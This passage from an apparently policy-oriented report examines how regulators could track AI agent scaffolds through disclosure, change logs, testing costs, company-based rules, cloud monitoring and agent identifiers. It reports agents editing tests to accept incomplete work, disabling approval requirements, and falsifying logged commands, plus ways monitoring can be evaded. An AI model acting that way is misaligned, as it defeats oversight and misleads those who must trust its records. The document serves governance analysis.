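Companies voluntarily disclose far less than either proposal would require. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of the 30 agents in their index, including eight about safety and evaluation. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents, and could document such testing for only three.

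Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of the safety information missing, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Two companies, Moonshot AI and Manus, had the least, with information in only one category. HubSpot reported that an outside company had tested Breeze's security but did not publish the methods or results.

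Some companies seem more willing to publish evidence of capability than of safety. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without matching safety results. Seven of the 30 agents had a public scaffold, whose code anyone could inspect. For the other 23, outsiders could not have filled in most of the eight components.

A company with an empty entry may still have run tests, because the index uses only public information and what companies chose to send. Staufer and colleagues gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, and companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. This suggests that simply asking companies will not produce much more information. A confidential report to a regulator might, since companies could include results they would not show to competitors.

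### When a change requires a new report

The firm's scaffold might change every week, unlike the model's weights. Some agents also change their own scaffolds while they work. Gertler and colleagues therefore want records of what the builder released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any material changes during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end.

They define a material change as one that alters any of the eight components, the choice of model or the ability to save and reverse changes. The log would show the old and new settings, who or what requested the change, who authorised it and how long it lasted. Several small changes can add up to a serious loss of control. In one of their examples, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to modify files and then turns off the approval requirement for that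 tool.

This definition works for a log but is too broad for reports to a regulator, since a one-line change to the firm's instructions would count. The firm could log every change and send a new report only when it switched models, added a powerful tool, loosened a permission or raised the agent's score by more than a set amount. The firm should compare the score with that of the last reported version, not last week's. If the limit were five points and the agent gained two points a week, weekly comparisons would never require a report, even after the agent had gained 20 points in ten weeks.

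Software can handle much of the logging, so frequent changes to a scaffold don't justify keeping no record. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a simulated credit-processing system that rewrites its own scaffold but cannot alter the model. Each version gets a digest, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. The log links its entries so that any deletion or reordering can be detected. All 540 logs from the experiments, containing 43,814 records in total, passed this check.

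An agent's behaviour can change in ways that an accurate scaffold record doesn't show. The same paper points out that the scaffold may stay identical while the provider changes the model or a tool returns different data. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examined 27 platforms for running models and agents and found that none fixed the exact combination of model and configuration by default. On Vercel, for example, a customer's routing rules can switch the model without creating a new version of the product. Fourteen of the 27 platforms had no record of who approved a deployment.

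The firm can't report a model change it doesn't know about. Developers could solve this by giving every model version a permanent identifier and warning customers before replacing it. On the scaffold side, Gertler and colleagues could fill in most of the release-level fields for Claude Code from its public documentation, but the product does not automatically produce the three records they want for each run.

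### What the tests would cost

The comparison of models and scaffolds by Shi and colleagues gives a rough price for thorough testing. They spent over $300,000 on computation to test 16 pairings on all 6,627 tasks, with three attempts per task, or about $19,000 per pairing.

Suppose the law covers 1,000 systems and requires a test of this size every month. The computation would cost

$$1{,}000 \times 12 \times \$18{,}750 = \$225 \text{ million a year.}$$

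Testing 20 models twice a year, each in one scaffold, would cost $750,000. The system-level scheme is 300 times as expensive because it covers 50 times as many products and tests them six times as often. The numbers of systems and models are assumptions, since nobody knows how many products a future law would cover. But the total is proportional to both the number of systems and the frequency of testing, so it is easy to recalculate for other assumptions:

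| Scheme | Tests per year | Computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, twice a year | 40 | $750,000 |
| 1,000 systems, every month | 12,000 | $225 million |
| 1,000 systems, once a year | 1,000 | $18.8 million |
| Random 5% of 1,000 systems, every month | 600 | $11.3 million |
| 1,000 systems, every month, with a short test | 12,000 | Up to $3.5 million |

Monthly tests at the full price would cost the firm $225,000 a year, or 4.5% of its revenue. That would be a heavy burden for a company of twenty people, though not an impossible one.

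These figures leave out labour. If each monthly test occupied one person for a week, 12,000 tests would need about 250 full-time staff. The figures also leave out specialised tests for dangerous abilities, which need experts to design the tasks and read the logs. Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks cover many kinds of work, most of which have little to do with the danger from the firm's agent. A regulator could drop the irrelevant benchmarks and spend part of the savings on cybersecurity tests.

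The short test in the table is Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from the larger collection. One run cost between $4 and $293, depending on the model and scaffold. Even at the highest price, monthly tests would cost the firm about $3,500 a year.

However, short tests are less informative, perhaps least so in the firm's field. Shi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark usually ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.92. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the correlation was only 0.75. A short test can also mislead if it allows only one attempt per task. Running all 82 tasks once with GPT-5.5 in Codex cost $178. Giving the agent 200 attempts at each task, as the firm's product does, would cost about $35,600, nearly twice the average price of the full evaluation.

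Connecting agents to benchmarks is another expense that builders can share. If every builder wrote its own connection to every benchmark, 1,000 agents and 54 benchmarks would need 54,000 connections. Shi and colleagues use a common format in which each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection, for a total of 1,054. This would eliminate much of the engineering, but not the cost of computation.

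### Small firms and self-declaration

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that high costs could keep small companies out of the market or force them to leave. The simplest remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size, but this would exempt the firm, even though its product is a good reason to have the duty. Exempting agents that score low on the screening test would be better targeted, because it depends on the agent's ability.

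Much of the paperwork could also be automated. Many developers build agents with common frameworks, such as LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the current tools for coordinating agents. If these frameworks generated the scaffold record from the agent's settings, the firm would have little to write. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating records this way because separate documents soon go out of date.

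A regulator does not have to check every report in advance. The EU already relies on self-assessment for most of the systems on its high-risk list. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), only the biometric systems on the list, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessment. A firm could similarly test its own agent, declare the results and keep the evidence for an inspector.

Self-declaration works only if lying is risky. Suppose a regulator tests a random 5% of systems each year and always detects a false declaration, and companies care only about money. A company that saves $225,000 a year by skipping its tests would be deterred only by a fine of more than $4.5 million, which is nearly its annual revenue. If the tests cost only $3,500, a fine of just over $70,000 would be enough. Cheap duties are therefore easier to enforce as well as to afford. Testing a random 5% of systems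 every month would be a stronger deterrent, because each system would have a 46% chance of being tested at least once during the year.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also suggests that regulators could begin with light duties, such as registration or documentation, and use what they learn to decide whether stricter ones are needed. Goemans and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that system-level rules are premature. They admit that not all their proposals are ready to use, but argue that governments that wait until model-level rules have clearly failed will have nothing prepared. This is a good argument for building registers and tests now, but a weaker one for spending $225 million a year on them.

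### Secrecy, copying and duplicated work

The firm would resist publishing its prompts and private collection because they are much of what it has to sell, but a report doesn't need to contain them. The public version could state that the agent uses a private collection of past vulnerabilities and give a digest of its contents, while only authorised inspectors see the collection itself. Gertler and colleagues cite the software bill of materials as a precedent. This structured list of a program's components, formalised by the US government under an executive order, showed that partial disclosure can make software supply chains easier to audit.

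The original author of a scaffold that is already public may be a volunteer with no customers and no control over who copies the code or how they use it. A duty on such authors would be hard to enforce and might discourage them from publishing code that testers can examine. The duty makes more sense for companies that sell or operate agents built with the code. The model's developer can also test the public scaffold, and one test would be useful to everyone who runs an unmodified copy on that model.

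Developers could also share more of their test results with builders. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's requirement that developers give builders a good understanding of a model might extend to agents' uneven performance. Goemans and colleagues want developers to issue detailed model cards that explain the purpose and limits of their tests. If the firm knew that its developer had allowed only twenty runs with a simple scaffold, it could spend its budget on what the developer had left out.

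A developer could go further and test customers' agents for them, since it already has the model, the testing staff and the computers. But customers would not want to show their scaffolds to a possible competitor, and the developer would have an interest in finding that agents built on its model are safe. An independent laboratory paid by several developers would not compete with the customers, and it would have less interest in finding their agents safe.

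New duties could also repeat existing ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that builders may have to meet both ordinary cybersecurity standards and separate ones for AI. Adding another form for each authority would waste builders' time without making their agents safer. Several authorities could instead use a single scaffold record, and regulators could accept the model developer's tests so that builders examine only what their scaffolds add.

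### Builders who want to hide

All these arrangements depend on builders who have a business to protect. A criminal group that builds a similar agent to break into hospital networks will not register it, report its scaffold or answer an inspector's letter. If the group runs a model with public weights on its own computers, the regulator may not learn of the agent until after an attack.

A company with customers can also deceive a regulator. It could submit a version that makes twenty runs and sell one that makes two hundred. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent people from choosing a scaffold to produce the score they want. Inspectors could buy the product anonymously and test it, which should work against ordinary cheating but not if the company kept a more powerful version for a few trusted buyers.

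The agent itself may interfere with the record. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident in which agents had shared techniques for making their logged commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping logs where the agent cannot edit them and comparing them with independent observations of the system, but a builder who controls the computers can defeat both precautions.

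*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making businesses and online platforms check an agent's registration before they deal with it. An unregistered agent would then have difficulty buying something or opening an account. The checks would do little against an agent that breaks into a computer, because it does not need the owner's cooperation.

Reports from honest builders would still help defend against hostile ones. If the firm reported that its agent found serious flaws that the model's developer had missed, the developer and the regulator would learn that attackers with the same model might soon find them too. They could then warn software companies and restrict the riskiest uses before a criminal group built a similar agent. The warning would come too late if the criminals had built theirs before the firm did.

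## Placing duties on companies, cloud providers or agent infrastructure

A regulator could also learn about scaffolds without relying on reports about each model or product. It could make the largest AI developers report on all their work, ask cloud providers to watch how customers run models, or support shared systems that identify agents and record what they do. Goemans and colleagues discuss all three as additions to model-level rules.

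### Reports from the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Part of its ability came from reasoning for longer about each question.

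Scaffolds make the problem worse. A developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and the other a weaker model that knows about them. Separate reports on the two models could fail to reveal this danger.

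Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on constant monitoring and on the other systems around the model. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But many financial rules apply to a bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

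Their example of a trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten US companies are at the frontier. A developer might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies.

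A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on every model or system it was training, storing or deploying. It would say whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability. The same duties would apply whether the developer had trained a new model or put an old one in a new scaffold.

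This avoids having to define a "new model" in law, but the developer would still have to decide, at least at first, which gains are substantial. A numerical threshold, like the five-point rise suggested earlier for the firm's reports, would leave less room for argument.

The approach works best for a large developer's internal agents. Suppose the developer in the running example puts an unreleased model in a new scaffold and has 500 copies do AI research. Under the AI Act, the developer could argue that it had not yet placed the model on the market. A company-based duty would already apply because of the developer's spending in the previous year. If the law required disclosure before the developer acted on a major decision, the regulator could learn about the scaffold before anyone used it.

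California's SB 53 already requires summaries of risks from internal use, but it determines which companies must provide them partly by the compute they use to train a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives another reason to examine how developers use models internally. Developers can use large amounts of inference compute to produce better training data, train a stronger model on it and repeat the process. Their best internal models could improve greatly without outsiders knowing, which Ord considers an argument for company-based rules.

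The twenty-person firm, by contrast, would report nothing, because the $1 billion trigger is 200 times its annual revenue. It might remain exempt even if it grew, because the sample wording counts only spending on developing or training models. A company that spent $2 billion on scaffolds for other companies' models could therefore be exempt too. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and legislators could add spending on agents, but they would then have to avoid covering every large bank that builds agents for its own staff.

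### Objections to company-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their company-based approach would still be necessary but might not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They have no very good answer for the remaining risk. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar problem with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A covered developer could report its decision to publish the weights, but it could not report on the scaffolds that others later build around the model.

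Goemans and colleagues also worry that licences or entry requirements would favour established companies. A $1 billion threshold weakens this objection because it exempts start-ups. It could still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, since its established rivals would already have compliance departments.

Their other concern is box-ticking. A developer could set up a committee that approves every new scaffold without requiring any tests, and still send the regulator a complete record of approvals. This risk is serious if the law regulates only procedures, but smaller if developers must also submit test results, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice.

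Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors also suggest rules for organisations, partly to avoid arguments over how to count compute. But they see training compute as a useful first filter, since they expect the organisations that spend the most to keep producing frontier abilities. For the same reason, a company-based rule would probably cover most new frontier models, but it would be much less likely to cover an unusual scaffold built on one of them.

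### Why cloud providers might notice more

The developer or cloud company that runs a model for customers can see how much computation each customer uses. According to Ord, this information might matter to a regulator because a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

This example depends on how well inference compute substitutes for training compute. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is worth about 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Raising inference by a factor of 10,000 means four tenfold increases, so the equivalent increase in training compute is between

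$$3^4 = 81 \quad \text{and} \quad 10^4 = 10{,}000.$$

The model would therefore perform like one trained with between $8 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{28}$ operations. Both figures exceed the EU threshold, but only the upper one exceeds California's. The gain could be much smaller, because performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an earlier version of the work, predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" rules based on training compute. The later version says more cautiously that this growth could undermine them, and notes that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute.

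### Customer checks, usage and content

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways for a cloud provider to look for dangerous use. It can check who its customers are, look for unusual patterns in how much computation they use, or have software examine their prompts and outputs for signs of misuse.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The major providers count the tokens in every request for billing, often counting reasoning tokens separately, and link requests to customer accounts. But the paper judges none of the 20 adequate against a company that has the resources of a state and runs the model itself.

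In the firm's case, a provider might see 200 long sessions start with the same piece of code. If it examined the content, it would also see debugger output, crash logs and extracts from the private collection of past vulnerabilities. Cloud monitoring would therefore be best at revealing gains from extra runs. It would show some of the effect of tools, and only the private data that the scaffold sent to the model.

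Heavy token use is a poor measure of an agent's ability. An alarm based on token use would be more likely to flag a wasteful scaffold, such as OpenCode in Vats and Golev's tests, than an efficient one that works just as well. It would also miss the twentyfold improvement from the firm's tools and data if each run used as many tokens as before.

Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous use will always stand out, because ordinary customers may also use large amounts of inference. They consider the methods most promising in combination. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers, 20 of whom are preparing attacks:

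| Stage | Attackers flagged | Other customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usage alarm: detects 80% of attackers, wrongly flags 2% of others | 16 | About 2,000 |
| Content check on flagged accounts: detects 90% of attackers, wrongly flags 1% of others | About 14 | About 20 |

The provider could then examine 34 accounts instead of 2,016. These invented figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a legitimate security company would probably trigger both. Verifying customers helps, because heavy use and talk of exploits are normal for a company that looks for vulnerabilities. Verification would also help an attacker who set up a convincing security company.

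### Privacy and other limits of cloud monitoring

Goemans and colleagues concede that nobody has studied the legal, technical and commercial feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth. Critics have called customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Content monitoring might be too costly or unlawful at the necessary scale, even with techniques that protect privacy. The firm's monitored content would include customers' unpublished code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Such records would be valuable to a thief, so a hospital might reasonably refuse to let a cloud provider keep them.

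Keeping less data protects customers but makes investigations harder. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. An investigator who learned of an attack four months later might find no record of the prompts unless the provider had saved them in response to an earlier alarm.

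Providers also see less when a customer rents chips to run an open-weight model. They can measure how busy the chips are, but they don't receive a token count or a copy of each prompt. Goemans and colleagues say that monitoring content here might require advances in confidential computing, in which special hardware processes data without exposing it to the computer's owner. If the customer owns the computers, no cloud provider is involved.

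A customer can also divide its work among providers. Ord points out that inference, unlike a large training run, can easily be spread across many locations and suppliers, which makes customer checks less effective. If the firm split its 200 runs evenly among three providers, each would see about 67. It might do so for ordinary reasons, such as combining models from several developers.

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes a more open approach. Providers would declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer could request in one call, and tests for dangerous abilities would have to use that amount. For high-risk uses, providers would keep records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request. In the poster's example, which is close to the firm's product, a model below the training-compute threshold looks harmless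 in a standard test but becomes much more dangerous in an agent that tries one attack after another and looks up newly disclosed flaws.

Testing at a higher budget would catch some of this danger. But the per-call limit is the wrong figure for an agent, because the firm's agent might make hundreds of calls in each of its 200 runs without ever exceeding it. A limit on total computation per job would be more informative, but the provider would need to know which calls belonged to the same job. Caparelli Piochi also accepts that such declarations work only where a provider controls the infrastructure, and that reasoning records are useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer.

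### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

An identifier attached to each request could show which calls belong to the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes identifiers in agent infrastructure, which it defines as shared technical systems outside agents that affect how agents interact with the rest of the world. Each identifier would refer to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. It could link to a person or company accountable for the agent, and to certificates about the agent's tools, abilities and freedom to act without approval. The link to the person or company need not be public, just as a car's number plate lets the authorities find the driver without displaying the driver's name.

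Suppose one of the firm's customers directs the agent at a hospital's network, and the agent starts ten sub-agents to probe different servers. Without identifiers, the hospital might see only ten internet addresses, which can change or belong to several users. With identifiers:

1. The hospital's logs record an identifier for each sub-agent, and all ten link to the agent that started them.
2. The hospital includes the identifiers in an incident report.
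3. An authorised investigator uses them to find the customer, the firm, the scaffold version and the model.
4. If other hospitals report the same version, the regulator can ask the firm to suspend it.

Chan and colleagues explain that existing login tokens can't do this because each works with only one service and does not connect sub-agents to their parent agent.

Chan and colleagues would also let agents file incident reports about other agents. The company running an agent often can't see what happens to the people and systems the agent deals with, but those on the other side of the interaction can. Such reports may be the only source of information about an agent running on a private computer. But agents could produce large numbers of convincing false reports, which attackers might use to distract investigators. A report about an anonymous agent might contain little that anyone could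 follow up.

### Whether an identifier reveals a new scaffold

An identifier is more useful for monitoring scaffolds if it changes when the scaffold does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts, such as a digital signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check the identity each time the agent took a critical action. If the firm added a debugger, the signature would no longer match, and the next check could stop the agent until someone approved the new version.

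The check would not show how much the debugger had helped. It might also miss a large addition to the firm's private collection, because a signature of the code and model might not cover the data. A regulator would need a certificate with test results for each important version. Chan and colleagues say that certifying an agent's abilities after such modifications would probably require analysis of its activity logs, and that nobody has worked out how to do this while protecting privacy.

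Certificates are also only as reliable as the organisations that issue them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Dishonest companies may have had more to gain from a certificate, and weak checks could create the same problem for agents.

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, asked companies in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how they might identify agents and what information an identifier needs. The law firm Pillsbury says this work may lead to a demonstration project, and that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence government purchasing and what regulators expect.

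NIST has since said that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. It returned to the subject in an October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). This work mainly concerns who may use which data and tools. It could help a regulator trace the firm's agent, but not judge how many vulnerabilities the agent can find.

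Identity systems also need to be adapted to agents. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the systems organisations have put in place fall short of what people and agents expect. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the US government had no unified way of identifying agents across its agencies. A system that works across companies and countries would be even harder to build, because identifiers help only if other parties recognise them.

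Identifiers create privacy problems too. Attackers could steal them, or use leaked logs to learn which services a valuable agent uses and where to trick it. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold people's identities and disclose them only under set conditions, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

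### How many parties, and how early

The approaches differ in how many organisations a regulator must deal with and when it would notice a new scaffold:

| Approach | Parties | Large developer's internal scaffold | Firm's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Five to ten in the US | Before use, if the law requires early disclosure | Only if a covered developer learns of it |
| Cloud monitoring | A few large providers and many smaller ones | During use, if an outside provider can see it | During use, if the volume or content sets off an alarm |
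| Agent infrastructure | Many builders, operators and online services, perhaps through a few registries | Before use, if internal agents must register | Before use if the firm registers it, otherwise at a later check or after an incident |

Company reporting involves the fewest parties, so a regulator could have staff who know each developer well. Agent identifiers involve the most parties, but a registry could group running copies by scaffold version. If a firm had 300 customers and each started 200 runs, the registry would list 60,000 running copies but perhaps only one scaffold version to test.

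Cloud monitoring has nothing to observe until someone runs the model, so it usually comes too late for a regulator to test a scaffold before customers use it. But it can work without the builder's cooperation, so it might detect a firm that had ignored a duty to register, as long as the firm's cloud provider was monitoring.

Like system-level duties, these approaches would give no early warning of criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend making society more resilient to attacks as well as trying to prevent them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also call for large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, including with frontier models, if dangerous abilities become widespread. A hospital that had used an agent like the firm's to find and repair its own security flaws would be harder to attack, regardless of who built the attacker's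 scaffold.
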